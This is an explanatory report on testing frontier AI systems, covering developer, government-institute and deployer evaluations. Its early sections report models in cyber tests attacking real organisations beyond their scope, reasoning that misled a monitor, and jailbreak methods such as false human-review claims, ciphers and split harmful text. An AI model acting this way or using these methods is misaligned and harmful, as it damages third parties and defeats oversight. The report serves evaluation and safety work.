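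Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests because of three incidents it found in a review of 141,006 test runs. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces them to six runs, all in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing partner. The models were told to attack a fictional target. Anthropic's prompt ruled out internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it available. The models reached the systems of three real organisations and generally treated them as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

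Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection. Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular built the environment, and apparently neither had checked that the two matched. Either could have found the problem by testing the connection beforehand or watching the runs live. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Irregular told Axios it was conducting its own investigation.

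Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At the time, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and only afterwards. Someone reading a random 1% of these runs would have had a 94% chance of missing all six (0.99^6 ≈ 0.94).

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR's investigation, Anthropic found a set that its full review had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude, and the search found no further cases as serious. METR's investigation thus helped bring an incident to light before it began, because Anthropic had to prepare its records for an outsider.

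Anthropic also had to revise its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it acknowledged relying too heavily on what the models said about their beliefs. It now thinks that the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers replayed the worst case and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. METR's investigation gives an outside evaluator a chance to test this second explanation.

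On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own cybersecurity tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. In this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so checking for an accidental connection would not have helped.

Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to accept a set of duties, which Anthropic says it also follows. The first is the isolation check before each test. By default, the only permitted connection is to the model. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner must first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

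Every prompt must also state which targets and actions are in scope, and must phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which remain clear even if the network is misconfigured. If a prompt instead says "You do not have internet access" and this turns out to be false, a model may conclude that everything it can reach is part of the exercise. None of the prompts in the four incidents told the model which systems it could attack.

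The third duty is live monitoring. A monitor that knows the scope of the exercise must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and must end the run and alert a person if the model goes out of scope. Checking the reasoning alone isn't enough. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor that checks a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the worst incident, because the model's arguments led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Such arguments are less likely to mislead a monitor that also checks network records, which show where the traffic went.

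These duties should make the same misunderstanding much less likely, but they also give the developer a say in how outsiders run their tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the opposite, because a developer that can watch an evaluator's tests could train its next model to pass them. An evaluator could address both concerns by running the monitor itself and telling the developer only about breaches, as long as someone other than the developer occasionally checks that the monitor works.

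## Testing by government institutes

Government testers can ask colleagues whose job is to track hostile states how those states might misuse an AI model, while an outside evaluator such as METR has to work this out largely from public information. Anthropic, which began working with the US and UK institutes around 2024, particularly values their expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack, and how). Such expertise matters most in testing for weapons and cyberattack risks, because some of the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers is classified.

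Governments are also well placed to compare rival companies' models, because a developer can try a competitor's public product but won't get the unreleased version with the safeguards removed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. According to The Decoder, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to submit new models to CAISI, the US institute within NIST.

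A government institute earns nothing when a model sells, but it may have other reasons to want a company to do well. In October 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its duties, as listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring US dominance of international standards. Staff with those duties might hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses an American developer.

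### What the institutes lack

Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model, though the European Commission, as a regulator, has powers of this kind. A company can decline an institute's request, send a late version or withhold documents, and the institute can do little except complain.

Money is also short in the United States. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. METR's donors committed about seven times CAISSI's annual budget in six months. The computing alone for METR's short investigation at OpenAI would have used 4% of that budget.

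Institutes can save some effort by sharing the work. Since late 2024, an international network of institutes has held joint exercises in which several members run the same tests on the same models, mainly to see where their methods produce different results.

### How an engagement runs

Anthropic first consulted with the two institutes, then began giving them regular access at various stages of development. The company's 2025 account focuses on attacks on its Constitutional Classifiers, filters designed to detect jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). The institutes tested several versions of these filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

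Anthropic gave the testers a range of configurations, from a model with no safeguards to one with all of them. The testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. They also got "helpful-only" versions, which don't refuse harmful requests, to measure what the model could do and score how harmful its answers were.

The testers received internal documents too, including the design of the safeguards, their known weaknesses and the specific requests they should block. They could also see the score that the classifier gave each attempt, so they knew whether a failed attempt had come close. An ordinary attacker usually learns only whether an attack worked.

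With this access, the testers found that early classifiers would let an attack through if it included a false statement that a human had already reviewed the exchange. In other attacks, they hid requests in ciphers or split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic patched the false-review weakness. But after the testers found a sophisticated universal jailbreak, a method that works for many different harmful requests, the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. The testers also built a system that improves attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

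The work continued after release. At critical times, Anthropic and the testers were in touch daily. The company thinks testers find more complex weaknesses in long collaborations than in single evaluations. This is plausible, since the testers could attack each fix as well as the original flaw.

Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts or the time each attack took, so readers can't tell from its account how hard the final safeguards were to break. The account also mostly describes testing done to learn about the safeguards and repair them. Testers who have spent months helping to fix a defence know it very well, but they may not be the best people to judge whether it is good enough.

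The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test that the institute ran before OpenAI released the model. The testers asked GPT-6 Astra to complete a cybersecurity exercise and watched whether it tended to attack targets outside the exercise, for example by tampering with software that other people rely on. They used other language models to simulate everything it could reach, so none of its actions could affect a real system.

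With its cyber filters switched off, GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Comparing models is probably more reliable than relying on any one model's rate, although the comparison could still be distorted if the newest model recognises simulations more often than the older ones.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that moved much of the US government's AI testing towards the intelligence agencies. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to do two things in consultation with other officials.

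The agencies had to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

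They also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

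The order's wording sets an earlier limit on this access than public release, which news reports often give as the limit. If a developer gave a model to banks and power companies in March and to everyone else in May, the 30 days would end in March. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon could fall below the threshold.

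An express clause at the end of Section 3 bars reading it as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. Just Security points out that the administration couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for the review. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, raised objections with the president in person, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Sacks later praised the change to 30 days because it would let companies take part without delaying their releases. That reason has little to do with how long good testing takes. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks. A month is enough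 for automated hacking tests that finish in hours or days, but it would leave little time for the repeated rounds of attack and repair that Anthropic found useful.

Some critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. Later in June, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company strengthened their security, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request before its general release in July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) takes these cases as proof of a de facto preapproval system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches much the same conclusion.

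A company that had watched both interventions would think carefully before declining an invitation, though they came before the framework existed and so aren't direct evidence of how it works. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that the government hadn't hired the experts it needed and was deciding what to approve by an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as quoted by PYMNTS.

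### The August framework

On 3 August, a White House official announced that the administration had finished the framework, but gave no details of the metrics or of how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios, 2026, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia.

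The White House decided not to publish the framework. Those at the meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so the companies have been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it.

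Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the main points. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

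Testing a nearly finished model shows the government what the first users will get, but faults are harder to get repaired at that stage because the developer has completed most of the training and probably set a launch date. Anthropic avoided this problem by giving the institutes prototypes of its safeguards as well as later versions.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) objects that the exclusion will become harder to defend if open models approach the hacking abilities of closed ones. The objection seems right for testing before release, which may be more useful for an open model than for a closed one because no government can recall downloaded weights.

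A month after the briefing, companies still didn't know exactly how to start a review, who would see their models or which models qualified. One of Axios's sources said the government's definition of a frontier model amounted to telling developers they would know one when they made it. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but wouldn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

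### The role left to CAISSI

CAISI had been the federal government's main AI testing unit. Under the June order, the NSA director decides which models are covered, and the lead agencies must consult several bodies, including CAISI's parent, NIST. CAISI still leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also negotiates voluntary agreements with developers, helps write voluntary standards and assesses foreign models.

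CAISI has broad duties for a body with its budget and recent history. In April 2026, its new director lost the job within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

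The centre has also become much less open. In June, administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by Gizmodo. The pause may not have covered everything, because the centre completed and listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released on 16 June. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

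Some of the centre's remaining work is public. In October, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from the company's partnership with the centre. Building tests with a private company is a sensible way to make the most of a small budget, and the NSA's cyber benchmark doesn't cover chemistry. But a benchmark doesn't show the public how any particular model performed, which the centre's reports used to do.

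### Who checks the threshold

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. If the threshold is too high, or the benchmark misses an important kind of attack, no outsider has both the expertise and the standing to notice. The order requires the director to consult other officials, and three agencies share responsibility for the benchmark, but they all belong to the same administration. The developers whose models they assess can't see how the benchmark works.

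Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since companies currently can't tell whether they qualify.

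The proposal would slow the process, though Liu considers the delay manageable. Having an extra assessor review every model could take up much of the 30 days. It would be quicker for the assessor to examine the benchmark and threshold in advance and check a sample of decisions afterwards. The centres are also less independent than they appear, because they work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. They could catch technical mistakes but might be reluctant to accuse the NSA of bad faith.

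Forlini found no official explanation for keeping the framework secret. The case for keeping the benchmark itself secret is fairly strong. A published set of hacking tasks could show foreign governments which weaknesses American agencies know about. Developers could also train their models on the tasks, deliberately or by accident, until the scores meant little. Volkswagen was able to design software that recognised an emissions test partly because the test procedure was public.

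These arguments apply much less to the framework, which sets out who can see a model, how they must protect it and how long a review lasts. The order classifies only the benchmarking process. The administration could publish the rest with a few security details removed, and outsiders could then check whether agencies followed their own rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to hide the framework "baffling" and argued that secret, voluntary rules can't govern such an important technology.

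### Washington, London and the order of access

The better-funded of the two institutes is British, but most of the models it wants to test are American, so it depends on American policy as well as on the companies. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, October 2026), a Reuters summary of a Telegraph story, reports that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute before release, but had since reversed that decision.

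The request may explain why the UK institute didn't receive Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and OpenAI had released that model by 9 September, so the institute's early access seems to have changed from one model to the next within weeks.

The sequence seems to have become a problem because the order's timetable lets American agencies examine a covered model before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners". The UK institute has to wait for the American review to end if it counts as one of those partners, and may not get the model until release if it doesn't. Attendees at the August briefing couldn't tell whether foreign governments qualified, and in October, Conner still listed sharing with them as an open question.

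The US government has a reasonable argument for testing first. Each additional copy of a model that can break into computer networks must be protected, and American agencies may want serious weaknesses fixed before anyone else gets access. But the second institute has less time to test if it has to wait, and no time before release if the model is withheld until then. A second team can find weaknesses the first one missed, and the second institute has about eight times the budget of the first. Anthropic's earlier work shows that both institutes can test the same safeguards before release.

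The reversal removed an obstacle, but gave the UK institute no right to any model. Developers still decide what to send and when.

### A government check on OpenAI's rating

OpenAI rated the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical", the highest level in its framework. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network's design had gone through a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never succeeded.

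In its accompanying blog post of 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's rating for both models. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the model's true success rate is above about 78%, with 95% confidence (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). That figure applies only to this network in this setup.

The test had three main limitations. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. Switching off the safeguards doesn't weaken the support for the rating, which concerns the model's own abilities, but it means the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could achieve with the public version. The other two limitations are more serious, because a real company might notice an intruder within five hours,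 and the models might have succeeded less often without the extra access.

A government can also act on such a result in ways that a private evaluator can't. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

In this case, the institute confirmed a developer's warning about its own product. Developers have more to gain from understating a model's risk, since a lower rating means fewer safeguards and an easier release. The institute would therefore be a stronger check on OpenAI if it also tested models that the company had rated below "Critical" and published the results when it disagreed with the rating.

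## Testing by the organisation that puts the system to use

A hospital that wants to buy an AI system can read the developer's system card, an outside evaluator's report and perhaps a government institute's findings, and still not know whether the system will work on its wards. Most of the tests in these documents measure what a model can do or what an attacker could make it do, but the hospital needs to know what will happen when its nurses use the system on its patients. Similarly, a bank needs to know how a system will work with its customers, and a ministry needs to know how it will work with benefit claimants.

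### Why a good result does not transfer

Kalkar and colleagues would apply a finding only to the conditions recorded with it, because a different workflow, jurisdiction or group of users can change how a system performs and how much harm it can do. The record should include who operates the system, whom it affects, what data it receives and who makes the final decision. They also point out that an organisation may use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants. The same error rate may be acceptable for emails but not for screening, because an awkward email does little harm, while a bad shortlist can keep someone from getting a job.

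A different population can change the results even if the software behaves identically. Suppose a warning system catches 60% of patients who develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and wrongly flags 12% of everyone else. In a hospital where 6% of patients develop sepsis, about one in four flagged patients has it. In a hospital where only 2% do, about one in eleven flagged patients has it, and nurses may respond less urgently because they get about ten false alarms for each real one.

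### Setting the limits first

Before testing, the deployer should write down what the system is for, who will use it and which outcomes would be unacceptable. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) sets out a framework for this from the UK's Cross-Government Testing Community, meant for public bodies that build or buy AI. When planning, teams set targets such as a maximum error rate and classify the risk, so that a tool for correcting typos gets lighter checks than one that diagnoses disease. They then choose from nine testing modules, on topics such as fairness, resistance to attack, connections with other software and trials with users. For major changes, testing normally ends with a report that recommends going ahead, going ahead with conditions, or doing more work.

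CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) describes the framework as a shared baseline that any department can adapt. This is sensible for services that have little in common, but it lets each department set its own pass mark. A department that has already announced a new service may be tempted to set a low one. Recording the pass mark before the results are known at least makes it harder to change without anyone noticing.

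An average score can hide an unacceptable outcome. For example, the foundation behind jAImes, the German Parkinson's chatbot, could have set a rule in advance that any user who mentions suicide must receive crisis contacts. One user who mentioned suicide did not receive them, and a high average rating would not have revealed this.

The limits should also reflect how well people do the job now. A tool that misses one case in ten may improve on staff who miss two in ten, unless it misses cases that the staff would have caught.

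*Testing of the AI system*, guidance from Norway's health directorate (Helsedirektoratet), recommends that the contract with the vendor cover matters such as each side's responsibilities, the errors the buyer will accept and a plan for fixing problems.

### Local cases and the Epic sepsis model

The next step is to run the system on the deployer's own past cases, whose outcomes are already known. The best-known example of why this matters is a sepsis predictor from Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

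In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside validation of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranked patients with sepsis above the others, was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. MedCity News (2021) misread the figure as the share of patients that the model classified correctly.

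At the alert setting the researchers tested, the model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It did identify 183 patients with sepsis, or 7% of all sepsis patients, who had not received timely antibiotics. Andrew Wong, the lead author, told MedCity News that the model had "only minimal benefit above usual clinical practice".

Epic and the researchers had measured different things. One of the researchers, quoted in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, didn't think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, but considered its definition of sepsis, which was based on billing codes, imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

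Results from other hospitals varied even more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside validations of the first version produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital that relied on another hospital's study could have greatly overestimated or underestimated how well the model would perform on its own patients.

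Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version is trained on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. For each health system, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

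| Health system | Patients who develop sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site, so the original criticism is out of date for hospitals that have switched. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, used the new version and that more than 100 still used the old one.

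Hospitals need to test even the new version locally. Michigan has to set the alert at 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would catch fewer if it copied Emory's setting of 37. The model also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and some hospitals take longer than others to get one. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis in that first hour with no blood count available, compared with about 10% at Emory.

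A local test also needs enough cases of what the system is meant to detect. If a hospital tests a system on 100 past cases of sepsis and it detects 60% of them, the true detection rate could be up to about 10 percentage points higher or lower. The hospital would need 400 sepsis cases to halve that margin. Adding thousands of patients without sepsis wouldn't reduce it, because the detection rate is calculated only from patients who had sepsis.

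### Testing with the people who will use it

Bean and colleagues designed their study to find out what people will type into a chatbot and do with its answers, which past records can't show. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned the 1,298 participants to one of three models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. They collected 600 responses from each group.

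People using the models named relevant conditions far less often than the models did alone. They also chose the right response less often, in fewer than 44.2% of cases, compared with 56.3% for the models alone. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models, and the two groups chose the right response about equally often.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also sometimes gave inconsistent advice. When two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Across all the conversations, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, about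 a third of which were correct, and users were little better than chance at picking out the right ones.

Bean and colleagues tried two ways a deployer might avoid the expense of recruiting people, and neither worked. They first gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and the models sometimes scored above 80% where their users had scored below 20%. They also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and did best on different scenarios.

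Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current products. They expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models and human participants. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* both address the problem using written messages instead of people. The participants in the original experiment were also healthy people imagining an illness, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or might panic.

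There is some evidence that a purpose-built tool can help. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which patients were less uncertain and made more appropriate use of health services after using a platform designed for assessing symptoms. Poor results with one chatbot therefore don't mean that every product will do poorly, which is one more reason to test the product in question.

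Professional staff need testing as well. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system's help than without it, and did worse than the system alone. Staff can also trust a system too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors made 736 pairs of decisions about skin problems with help from a model. Their invitation didn't mention that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall, but they also relied on the model when it was wrong. A hospital can run a similar test by including cases it knows the system gets wrong and counting how often staff accept its answers.

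NIST's ARIA programme examines each application at three levels: model testing (scripted prompts that check whether it does what its makers claim), red teaming, and field testing with people. In the 2025 pilot, the meal planner looked riskier than the television chatbot in model testing but less risky in field testing. The two applications do different jobs, and the pilot was too small to show which level best predicts real use. But a buyer who compared two products only on scripted prompts could easily choose the worse one.

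A small trial with users can be worthwhile because common misunderstandings will show up quickly, but it provides little evidence about uncommon ones. If 30 people use a benefits chatbot without a serious error, up to about 10% of later users could still encounter one.

### Running the system without acting on it

In a silent run, the system receives live data and produces its output, but staff carry on as before without seeing it. The deployer later compares the output with what happened. This can reveal problems that don't show up in old records, such as a laboratory result that reaches the system two hours late. It also shows how many alerts staff would have had to answer. With the second version of Epic's sepsis model, hospitals would have to handle or suppress 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours.

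A silent run also avoids a circular result. In the 2026 study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics. Once alerts are live, a nurse may respond to one by requesting those orders, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, although the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the switch. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, so the new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran in the background. This let them compare the two versions on the same patients.

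The run has to last long enough to include the cases that matter. A hospital that admits 1,000 patients a week and sees sepsis in 2% of them would need five weeks to collect 100 cases. To test a chatbot, the deployer can have it draft answers to questions that staff are already answering, and ask experts to mark both sets of answers without knowing which came from the chatbot.

Nobody acts on the system's output during a silent run, so the run can't show whether the system helps anyone. Even the 2026 study of live alerts didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

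### Widening use in steps

A deployer should start acting on a system's output with only a few people, under close supervision and with agreed grounds for stopping. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes such a first step. Doctors watched every chat and could stop it on safety grounds set in advance. They never had to, though they corrected or added to up to six chats. The study took place at one hospital, had no comparison group and was funded by Google's parent company. Even with no safety stops in 98 chats, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three.

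In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. The pilot is one of three new AI pilots in the state, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that doctors' oversight loosens in three stages. The table shows what a perfect record at each stage would establish with 95% confidence.

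| Patients | What the doctor does | Highest error rate that a clean record allows | Errors at that rate in the next 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% | 300 |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | 0.6% | 60 |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

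The change after the 100th patient matters most, because from then on a doctor can find a mistake only after the patient has the prescription. Even if the system made no mistakes with the first 100 patients, 3% of its prescriptions could still be wrong. That error rate is probably tolerable for a short list of acne creams, since most mistakes would be mild and a doctor could correct them within days, but the same schedule would be reckless for blood thinners.

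Both early stages could easily miss a serious but rare mistake. If the system makes one for every 1,000 patients, there is a 61% chance that it will make none in the first 500 (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61).

These figures also assume that the doctors notice every error. If they catch only half, the limits double to 6% and 1.2%. A doctor who has approved 80 sensible prescriptions in a row may not read the 81st carefully, and false reliance of the kind found in the skin study would leave errors out of the record. Asking doctors to choose a treatment before seeing the system's choice, at least for some patients, would help.

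A deployer that plans to relax supervision after a set number of patients also needs to decide what would tighten it again. One error in the first 100 patients would raise the upper limit on the error rate from 3% to about 4.7%, which might justify another 100 under full approval. A single dangerous prescription could be grounds for stopping altogether. The count should probably start again if the company replaces the underlying model.

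The weekly sample needs a minimum size. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 5%. A doctor who checks 20 prescriptions a week has a 36% chance of finding no errors in the first week (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). With 60 a week, the chance falls to about 5%.

The state's approval shouldn't reassure patients too much. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for 12 months and states that this is not an endorsement of Nolla Health's use of AI. The company is also the organisation putting the system to use, so no separate hospital decides whether the results are good enough to move to the next stage.

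### What deployers need from developers

Few deployers could carry out all these steps alone. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without validating them first. A large teaching hospital employs statisticians who can do the work, but a small clinic or a local council probably doesn't. Organisations could share the work, as four health systems did in the 2026 sepsis study. They followed one method, each analysed its own records, and they pooled the results without exchanging patient data. Smaller organisations could join such a group and contribute cases, though each would still have to check its own alert setting and workflow.

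Lack of access is harder to fix. Kalkar and colleagues report that when Michigan's state auditor tried to examine an algorithmic system at the state's unemployment agency, the agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data requests and failed to provide complete and credible data in time. An organisation in this position can't explain its decisions to the people they affect.

At a minimum, a developer should tell the deployer which version it is getting and give notice before changing it. The developer should also share its own test results, including the errors, and explain how it defined a correct answer. Michigan's dispute with Epic was about that definition. The developer should disclose known weaknesses, such as the sepsis model's unreliable first hour, and provide the logs a deployer needs to investigate a complaint. The contract should let the deployer test the product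 and publish what it finds.

Some of this information is less available than it should be. Wong and colleagues reported Epic's own accuracy figures for the second version and cited a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company as the source. The figures (0.83 to 0.86 at three sites) were in line with what the researchers later found, so Epic had little to lose by publishing them.

Developers have trade secrets to protect, so Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an independent evaluator could see the confidential material and give the deployer only the findings relevant to its own use. They also want the law to require developers to share information with evaluators of deployed systems, as EU law already does for companies that build products on general-purpose models. Without such a law, most deployers will get only what they negotiate, and they have the most bargaining power before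 they sign a contract.

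## Testing after release

Once a system is public, its users try more things in a day than its developer tried in months of testing. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every million conversations, that answer would almost certainly not appear in a test of 10,000 conversations, but it would reach about ten people a day if the public held 10 million conversations daily.

After release, people also misuse AI systems in ways that testers didn't think of or couldn't reproduce. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), citing public reports, says the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A tester with only the model could have measured its hacking skill, but not what it would achieve inside someone else's tool.

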